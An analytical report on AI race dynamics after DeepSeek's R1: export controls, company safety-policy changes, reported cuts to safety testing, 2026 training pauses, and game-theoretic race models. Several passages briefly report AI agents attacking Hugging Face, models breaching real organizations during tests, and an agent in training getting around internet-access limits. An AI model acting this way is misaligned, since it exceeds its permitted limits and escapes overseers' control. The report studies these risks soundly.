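The US government didn't respond to R1 as it had to Sputnik in 1957, though some people called R1 a second Sputnik. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* points out that after Sputnik, Congress tripled the National Science Foundation's funding within a year, and the government soon created NASA. In 2025 Trump proposed cutting the foundation's budget by 56%. Private companies mostly kept to their plans. Microsoft and Meta maintained their spending on data centers, and the $500 billion Stargate project, led by OpenAI and SoftBank, predated the crash.

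### DeepSeek as an arm of the state

Two documents that spring described DeepSeek in much more threatening terms. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, which brought China into every proposal, OpenAI argued that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, and compared the risk of relying on its models to that of relying on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

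In April the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called the company a profound threat to national security. The committee accused it of sending Americans' data to China, shaping its answers to suit the Communist Party, relying on tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, and copying American models. OpenAI supplied part of the evidence for the copying charge, telling the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

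Anyone could confirm the charge of censorship by asking DeepSeek's chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it refused to discuss. Outsiders can't check the copying charge directly because DeepSeek has not published its training data. During Nature's review, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3 had trained on web pages that would have included some AI-written text. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested DeepSeek didn't need to copy.

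The claim that the state controlled DeepSeek is the weakest part of the case, at least for the period when the company built these models. Goodrich, who regards China as a formidable rival, called DeepSeek an outlier with no strong connection to the government. Liang did meet Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1, and Goodrich expected the Communist Party to watch the company closely after its success. China's government can put pressure on any company, so officials had reason to worry about what DeepSeek might do for it later. But OpenAI described state control as already existing. DeepSeek was also OpenAI's competitor, and it gave away a model about as good as one OpenAI charged for.

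### Did OpenAI bring any release forward?

On the evening of the crash, Altman called R1 "an impressive model", promised much better ones, and added that "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). This is the most direct public statement that DeepSeek made an American company move faster, but the release dates give it little support.

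| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2024 | Announced o3 and o3-mini, with o3-mini due around the end of January |
| January 17, 2025 | Altman said o3-mini would come in a couple of weeks |
| January 27 | Altman promised to pull up some releases |
| January 31 | Released o3-mini |
| February 2 | Released deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources |
| February 12 | Altman said o3 would not come out separately but as part of GPT-5, within months |
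| April 16 | Released o3 separately after all |
| August 7 | Released GPT-5 |

OpenAI released o3-mini on the schedule it had given before Altman made his promise. It had given no public date for deep research, so outsiders cannot tell whether that came early. GPT-5, the most important release on the list, took about six months. No product on the list can be shown to have come out before its published date.

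On January 23, three days after R1's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, and in early February the company began showing users more of the model's reasoning. R1 was already free to use and showed its reasoning, so competition is a likely reason for both changes. Neither change would have required OpenAI to cut short its safety checks.

Altman might also have moved internal deadlines that outsiders never saw, and a company can shorten its testing without changing a release date. But he wrote the post on the day investors were asking whether American AI companies had lost their advantage, so he had an obvious motive to promise speed. The post shows that a rival's release made haste sound attractive, but not that OpenAI deployed anything before it was ready.

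### One event, two arguments about export controls

People who wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and people who wanted looser ones both used DeepSeek's success to support their case. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, includes Rush Doshi's summary of the two camps. The "downplayers" suspected that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips and thought controls would matter more as models needed more computing power. The "hypers" thought that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, overcome them through innovation, or both, and that controls were therefore a mistake.

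Other fellows in the same collection gave reasons that point toward loosening export controls. Sebastian Elbaum attributed some of DeepSeek's gains to its lack of better hardware, which forced its engineers to use what they had more cleverly. Kat Duffy warned that the more the United States constrained Chinese developers, the more likely China was to lead in cheap, efficient AI, which most countries want more than AGI. Nvidia described R1 as an excellent advance made with fully compliant chips, and by May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the controls a failure.

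Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, he argued, but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. He therefore thought export controls could still keep China from reaching that scale, even though they had not stopped DeepSeek.

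In his essay, he assessed DeepSeek's capability separately from the stakes. He thought people had greatly overstated its threat to American leadership, and he did not regard its researchers as adversaries. Yet he called export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week before, because he feared that if China matched the United States in AI, it could then take a commanding lead on the world stage. A reader who accepted all his figures about DeepSeek but did not share that fear would feel much less urgency.

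DeepSeek's releases exposed a large gap in the original export controls but revealed much less about the stricter rules in force by then. DeepSeek said it had trained both models mainly on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023. Goodrich argued that if the Biden administration had closed that gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use its older A100s, and R1 would have taken longer to train. If the controls were meant to stop China from building any strong model, they had failed, but if they were meant to gain time, as Michael Horowitz wrote in the same Council collection, the open question was how much.

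After R1 came out, Republicans and Democrats called for restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licenses that effectively stopped the chip's sale to China, and in July it agreed to let sales resume.

### What later evidence showed

Before R1, many Americans had overestimated their country's lead over China. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the United States was two or three years ahead. Goodrich said in February 2025 that Americans had believed they were two years ahead, but that the lead now looked more like three to six months, and that the two countries might even be level on algorithms. Earlier, in 2018, the prevailing view was that China was winning, according to Engelsberg Ideas, because its companies had more consumer data and a government that mostly left them alone.

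Amodei's estimate was less dramatic than Goodrich's. He judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. R1 had followed o1 much more quickly, but he thought this was temporary. Companies had only just begun to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and at that stage spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a good base model could catch up cheaply. He expected that to end as spending on this training rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

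Later tests mostly support Amodei. In September 2025 CAISI compared several DeepSeek models, including an updated R1, with American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. In January R1 had been 27 times cheaper per unit of text than o1, so DeepSeek's most alarming advantage, its low price, had disappeared within eight months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but its cost comparison fits Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings.

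In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, within the range Amodei had given for V3 sixteen months earlier. The estimates used different methods, so they are only roughly comparable, but China had neither overtaken the United States nor fallen back to two years behind.

Investors reversed themselves sooner. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, having been worth about $3.5 trillion before the crash.

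CAISI's early tests of R1 could have given the government better evidence, but the results stalled internally. In the week of the crash, members of Congress, investors and reporters based their arguments about DeepSeek on the company's own benchmark scores, a cost figure that many of them misread, and chip counts that nobody could confirm.

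## Does fear of a rival lead to hastier deployment?

Fear of a rival has changed what American officials and companies say and has helped loosen some of the rules they follow. There is far less evidence that it has led anyone to release an AI system before finishing the usual checks. The best-documented cases of rushed testing come from American companies competing with one another. In 2026, two of those companies slowed parts of their work while competitors carried on.

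Statements, rules and releases need to be judged separately, because a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the next. A president can promise to beat China without changing any rules, and companies may keep testing as before even after a government drops a rule. Releases are the hardest to judge, because outsiders seldom learn how long the testing took.

### What changed in Washington

President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI a week before the alarm over DeepSeek's R1. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, which said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, security and safety test results to the government. It never required a model to pass a test before release, so the repeal let companies tell the government less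 but did not lift any condition on release.

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and the main rival was clearly China. The administration reasoned that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It was determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Yet the plan also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and it asked CAISI to examine frontier models for national security risks. An official who fears China may want American models tested more thoroughly, since a Chinese attacker could exploit their flaws. Most of the plan deals with data centers, exports and government use of AI, and little of it affects how long a company tests a model before release.

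On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define imperfect alignment, which could mean anything from a chatbot that misreads instructions to a system with aims of its own. He also gave no estimate of either risk.

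Hegseth backed the sentence with orders to give the department the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by law. The "blockers" he wants removed include testing, certification and the approvals software needs to run on military systems. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and report each month on how quickly the main projects deploy. In remarks published by Air University, he said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

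A developer has normally finished its own safety tests by the time it sells a model to the public, so any shortcuts would be in the department's checks for military use. Those checks can matter a great deal, since one of the seven projects Hegseth launched will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. His orders are good evidence that the rules changed, but they don't show that any system reached troops with a test skipped.

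Hegseth's memo refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never mentions China. He thinks the United States already leads its adversaries in military use of AI, and he attributes the race to the speed of America's own private sector. This isn't a worst-case assessment, because he doesn't claim that any adversary is close. A commander who believes he is ahead could give up some of that lead for testing, but Hegseth wants to extend it, and that goal makes haste look right however far behind the rival is.

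President Trump reasoned in much the same way in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues also quote him as claiming that the United States was "leading China, and all others". Later that month he said the country would not put on "brakes". He named China as a rival, but one that was behind. His refusal left the existing rules unchanged, so it is evidence only of his attitude.

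### Competitors in company safety policies

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced revised rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under these rules, it may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

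The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm when a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help without them. A criminal who can already get instructions for a weapon elsewhere gains little from getting them from OpenAI's model. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a second system that escapes control adds a new danger.

OpenAI tied the clause to a release, which outsiders can usually test, so a rumor about a rival's secret project shouldn't be enough to trigger it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had gone further, allowing weaker safeguards even if another developer was only about to reach a dangerous capability, which Anthropic would have had to judge for itself.

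Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism. The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own conditions have been met. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that even without the clause, the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works. It also credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly than before about how tests and safeguards fit together.

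In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold a model back. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, because a company that is level with its competitors can expect them to build a similar system whether it stops or not. But the condition depends on Anthropic's estimate of its competitors' progress. If it assumes the worst about their unreleased models, it will conclude that it has no significant lead and so no reason to pause. A pessimistic guess about a rival can weaken this promise more easily than it can weaken OpenAI's.

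### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025, days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper listed Meta, Google and xAI as competitors, all of them American.

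OpenAI attributed the change to efficiency, and its framework announcement gives some support for that explanation. Better reasoning methods let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that could keep up and continued slower expert reviews alongside them. An automated test run overnight may be as good as one that took a person two weeks. But some dangerous abilities appear only after people have worked with a model for a long time, and a tester with less than a week would probably miss them.

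The Washington Post had described a similar case in July 2024. OpenAI's staff squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week so that the company could launch the model that May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. It announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Few people outside the AI field had heard of DeepSeek at the time.

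Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google had also hurried, launching its Bard chatbot in response to ChatGPT although employees had warned that its answers were unreliable. According to the report, a senior manager overruled her own team's view that Bard wasn't ready. These three accounts rely heavily on insiders, some of whom may have had grievances, but they agree that the companies timed their launches around a competitor's product and fitted testing into the time left.

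The most direct evidence that fear of a Chinese rival hastens deployment is still Altman's promise after R1 to bring releases forward, but OpenAI's release dates do little to show that it did so. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI shortened any tests or that fear of a rival played a part.

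### The pauses of 2026

If fear of a rival always won, no leading company would have slowed down in 2026. Two of them did, several times.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Two weeks of training aimed at deployment, and its largest planned training run of this kind | The attack on Hugging Face by its agents, and the cyber abilities of its new model, Astra |
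| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had breached real organizations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
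| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

These measures burden the companies. The new monitoring that OpenAI announced in August takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow its releases. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. Worst-case assessment would predict haste in this situation, but OpenAI paused.

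Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. When it filed the prospectus, Anthropic had already decided to delay training its next model. Companies like to describe their own sacrifices, but Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate in this document.

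The companies paused less than the headlines might suggest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI began rolling it out two days later, on September 3, with stronger safeguards. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), although it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

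Most of the pauses also followed an accident. OpenAI slowed its training after its agents attacked another company, and Anthropic did so after finding that its own models had broken into real systems. Fear of a rival may therefore stop pushing companies to hurry only once a danger is visible, which is late if the danger is serious. An exception is Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei wrote was made in advance and not in response to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

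In the meantime, rivals kept releasing models, including strong open models from Chinese companies and four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's November essay.

Concern about competitors can also be a reason for better safeguards, because a company that expects others to soon build dangerous cyber tools has more reason to strengthen its own defenses. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), when OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that he felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

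### Was the rival Chinese or American?

Cases in which somebody reported shorter checks before a release involve American rivals. Cases that involve China are mostly statements and policies.

| Case | Rival | Shorter checks before a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order | None in the original promise, China in later defenses of it | None reported |
| AI Action Plan | China | None reported |
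| Pentagon strategy | Unnamed adversaries | Encouraged, but no case documented |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Any frontier developer | None reported |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Any competitor | None reported |
| Bard, 2023 | OpenAI and its partner Microsoft | Yes, according to insiders |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Probably Google, judging by the date | Yes, according to insiders |
| o3, 2025 | Meta, Google and xAI | Yes, according to insiders |

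The size of the leads helps explain this. In his November essay, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up almost half of a lead over another American company, but only about 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese ones. An executive deciding whether to test for another six weeks therefore has much more to fear from an American competitor than from a Chinese one.

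American companies also compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. If Google launches first, OpenAI may lose a contract that week. A strong Chinese model can hurt American companies too, especially if it is cheap and open, but many American businesses and government agencies won't use one.

Fear of China may still hasten deployment indirectly. Politicians who worry about falling behind China are less willing to impose binding tests, as the arguments over California's SB 1047 suggested. Without such tests, each American company sets its own release schedule, and competition with the others can lead it to hurry. Both steps are plausible and have some evidence behind them, but nobody has shown that together they sped up any particular release.

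### What players do in a simulated race

Experiments could in principle separate fear of a rival from other motives, and games come closest to such experiments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

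In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Players in the company roles spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but put most of their research into capability and turned to the missing safety work only near the end. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few others, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

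Players who took the danger seriously still deployed under pressure from their roles and their rivals, so ignorance of the danger can't explain the deployments. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

But the rules also push players to deploy early. Teams win by meeting set goals, and a team that holds back on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A real company that waits six weeks can still launch afterward. No player will lose a job or a life if the dice go badly. The sessions averaged under five hours, so players also had little time for the long arguments that can change a company's decision.

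Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they accept that they may have steered the stories. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and a fourth author, who had not run any games, led the session that gathered their recollections. At least 21 sessions took place in Britain and 7 in the United States, and none of the listed locations was in China. The Chinese teams' moves are therefore mostly evidence of how outsiders imagine Chinese leaders. This matters because the players representing China's leaders often sat with the Chinese company's team and planned moves with them without being told to.

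The facilitators also didn't run a version in which teams knew their rivals were far behind, so the results can't show how much of the haste came from fear and how much from wanting to win. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back real systems, which no team in the game did when it came time to deploy, though those systems were less transformative than the game's final technology. The game provides some evidence that concern about safety doesn't guarantee restraint, but weaker evidence about how often real companies will rush.

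### Why the cause remains uncertain

To show that worst-case assessment caused hasty deployment, a researcher would need evidence that a system was released before its checks were finished, and records or testimony linking that decision to a high estimate of a rival's capabilities. None of the known cases has both. In the reports on GPT-4o and o3, insiders blamed competitive pressure in general. OpenAI might have wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference even if it had known exactly what Google would announce, because being first wins attention and customers. Hegseth gave a rival as his reason for haste but claimed that the United States was ahead of it.

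Motives other than fear of a rival can also lead to hastier deployment. Trump's party objected to Biden's order on grounds of free speech and innovation. Pentagon leaders have complained for decades that the department buys technology too slowly. Companies that can improve a model every few weeks will spend less time testing each version, with or without a rival. A laboratory whose leaders fear a rival could behave identically to one whose investors are impatient, so outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. Chinese companies are even harder to judge because outsiders know little about how long they test their models or what makes them hurry.

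Anthropic's record is one hint that a company's position relative to its rivals affects its caution. Amodei wrote in October 2026, as quoted in Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It waited about four months when it believed it was well ahead. Its planned delay in November, when he described the leading laboratories as rarely more than a few months apart, was at least six weeks. A company that felt its rivals closing in might well shorten its delays like this. But the first delay was to a release and the second to the start of training, and Anthropic may extend the second if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards in January.

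## Would knowing more about the rival make the race safer?

Learning more about a rival makes a race safer if the rival turns out to be far behind, but can make it more dangerous if the rival turns out to be close. Since 2013, researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which each side trades safety for speed. The effect also depends on how much luck decides the winner, how badly each side wants to avoid losing, and whether the information is about the rival's capabilities or its intentions.

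### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

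A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, one of them ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can draw level by choosing *s* − *d*, and it can win by going very slightly lower. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard is indifferent when

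*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*)

which gives *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader chose more safety than this, the laggard would gain by undercutting it and would win the race. If the leader chose less, it would be running a risk it didn't need to run. It therefore chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for races in which every team knows every capability.

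The lead in this model is measured in units of safety. A lead of 0.3 means the laggard could catch up only by accepting an extra 30 percentage points of disaster risk. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into these units, so the model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not how large the risk is.

### Misjudging the lead

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that are mistaken about each other. The following example extends their formula to that case, with invented figures.

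Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.3. A leader who knows this chooses safety of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. A leader who assumes the worst and puts the lead at 0.1 chooses safety of 0.2, so the risk is 80%. The rival is equally capable in both cases, so the leader's mistake has doubled the risk.

A leader can also be too confident. If it believes its lead is 0.5, it chooses complete safety. A rival that knows the true gap can then win with safety just under 0.7. It will do so because winning this way is worth about 0.7 to it and losing is worth only 0.5.

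| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Who wins | Risk of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too low) | 0.2 | Leader | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (too high) | 1.0 | Rival | 30% | 0.35 |

Here the leader does worse by underestimating its lead than by overestimating it, even though overestimating makes it lose the race. With the same errors, the order reverses once enmity, *e*, rises above about two-thirds, because the leader then gets so little from a world in which the rival has won. But the risk of disaster is still higher when the leader underestimates its lead, so a government that greatly fears its rival may protect itself with a worst-case assessment while making the world less safe.

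*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. It therefore recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on intelligence about Chinese AI, for example by using electricity grid data to monitor data centers.

That advice works well in the example if the government starts out too pessimistic, because correcting its estimate would halve the risk. But accurate intelligence can increase the risk if the government starts out too optimistic. Suppose it believes its lead is 0.3 when it is actually 0.1. It chooses safety of 0.6, the rival undercuts it with 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If the government then learns the truth, it cuts its own safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

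### When it is safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so when *µ* is large, capability affects the result more than corner-cutting does.

If neither team knows either side's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A tiny cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by *s* × *e*. The same cut lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2, because it wins half the time and then runs the extra risk. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If both teams know both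 capabilities, the leader chooses *d*/*e*.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's best-known result is that ignorance is safest, and this holds in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more an information hazard. But the result requires teams to be ignorant of their own capability too. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It describes today's companies much less accurately, because they test their own models constantly.

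The last two columns are therefore the relevant comparison for a government deciding whether to learn more about a rival, and neither is always safer. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When they also know each other's capability, the winner takes large risks whenever the other team is close behind. As *µ* grows, weak winners become rare faster than close races do, so secrecy eventually becomes safer.

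The last column also assumes that both sides know everything. The paper doesn't analyze the case where one government improves its own intelligence while its rival remains uninformed.

Under full information, adding competitors raises the risk. With *µ* and *e* both set to 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. This matters for the American companies, several of which have models within a few months of each other.

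### How much luck decides the race

The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *g*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is what they call decisiveness. When *m* is 1, a state that is ahead by 0.3 wins about 57% of the time. When *m* is 6, it wins about 86% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *d*/*e*, as in the earlier model.

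Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same three information settings, which they call unknown, private and public. Public information affects the danger in two opposite ways. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. They find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private information. In the high-enmity case they simulate, private information becomes the safer of the two at a decisiveness of 6. The unknown setting is never more dangerous than the private one.

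The more luck affects who wins, the less a state gains by cutting corners on safety. Two states that know they are level restore safety quickly as luck becomes more important, since each was cutting it only to gain a slight edge. A state that is guessing about its rival does so more slowly. Openness therefore becomes relatively safer as the race becomes less predictable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. On this reasoning, states should share information early in a race but may be safer keeping secrets near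 the end.

A company that falls behind in AI can usually catch up within months. In that respect the race still looks undecisive, which would favor openness now. But in 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues described talk of imminent human-level AI as hype, citing experts who thought it was decades away. Many researchers now expect it much sooner, so the period in which openness helps may be shorter than they implied.

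Their historical cases are less convincing than the model. They treat the missile gap as a race under private information, in which the United States took risks because it thought it was behind, and suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. In their model, however, states with private information are uncertain about a rival but right about the range of possibilities. Around 1960 Washington was wrong about who was ahead, so the case is closer to the misjudged lead above. They contrast the missile gap with Sputnik, a public success that led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite program, and with South Africa's secret nuclear program, which set off no race. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't be used to test it.

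### When a laggard gambles

The models so far suggest that a large, well-known lead calms a race. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found an important exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), their paper on when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the risk to everyone falls if it catches up.

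A calculation with the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* shows why. It is illustrative and doesn't come from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. Suppose a laggard expects the leader to finish safely. If the laggard deploys a risky system now, it has a 20% chance of winning safely, a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing to the leader anyway. It gains *e* if it wins safely and loses 1 − *e* if it causes a disaster.

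With enmity of 0.9, the laggard's expected gain from gambling is 0.18 and its expected loss is 0.03, so it gambles. With enmity of 0.5, the gain is 0.10 and the loss is 0.15, so it waits. A much weaker laggard, with a 2% chance of winning, would wait even with enmity of 0.9. If the laggard has drawn level and has an even chance of winning safely by waiting, a gamble with a 20% chance of winning is no longer worthwhile, because the laggard now has more to lose.

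This complicates any plan to reassure a rival by showing it the true gap. If Beijing learned it was further behind than it had thought, it might accept second place, or it might feel forced into a desperate gamble, such as the action against Taiwan that Triolo warned of. Which response is more likely depends on how bad Chinese leaders think losing would be, and Washington wouldn't learn that from better information about American models.

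*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a dangerous technology safer can do less good than expected, or even do harm, if nobody is deploying it yet. A government that was too afraid to use the most powerful version may use it once it is somewhat safer. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore backfire if the improvement is small.

### Knowing whether the rival will hold back

A government can know exactly what a rival is able to build and still not know whether it will build it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, show when that second kind of information matters. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one comes first with probability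 *x*, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

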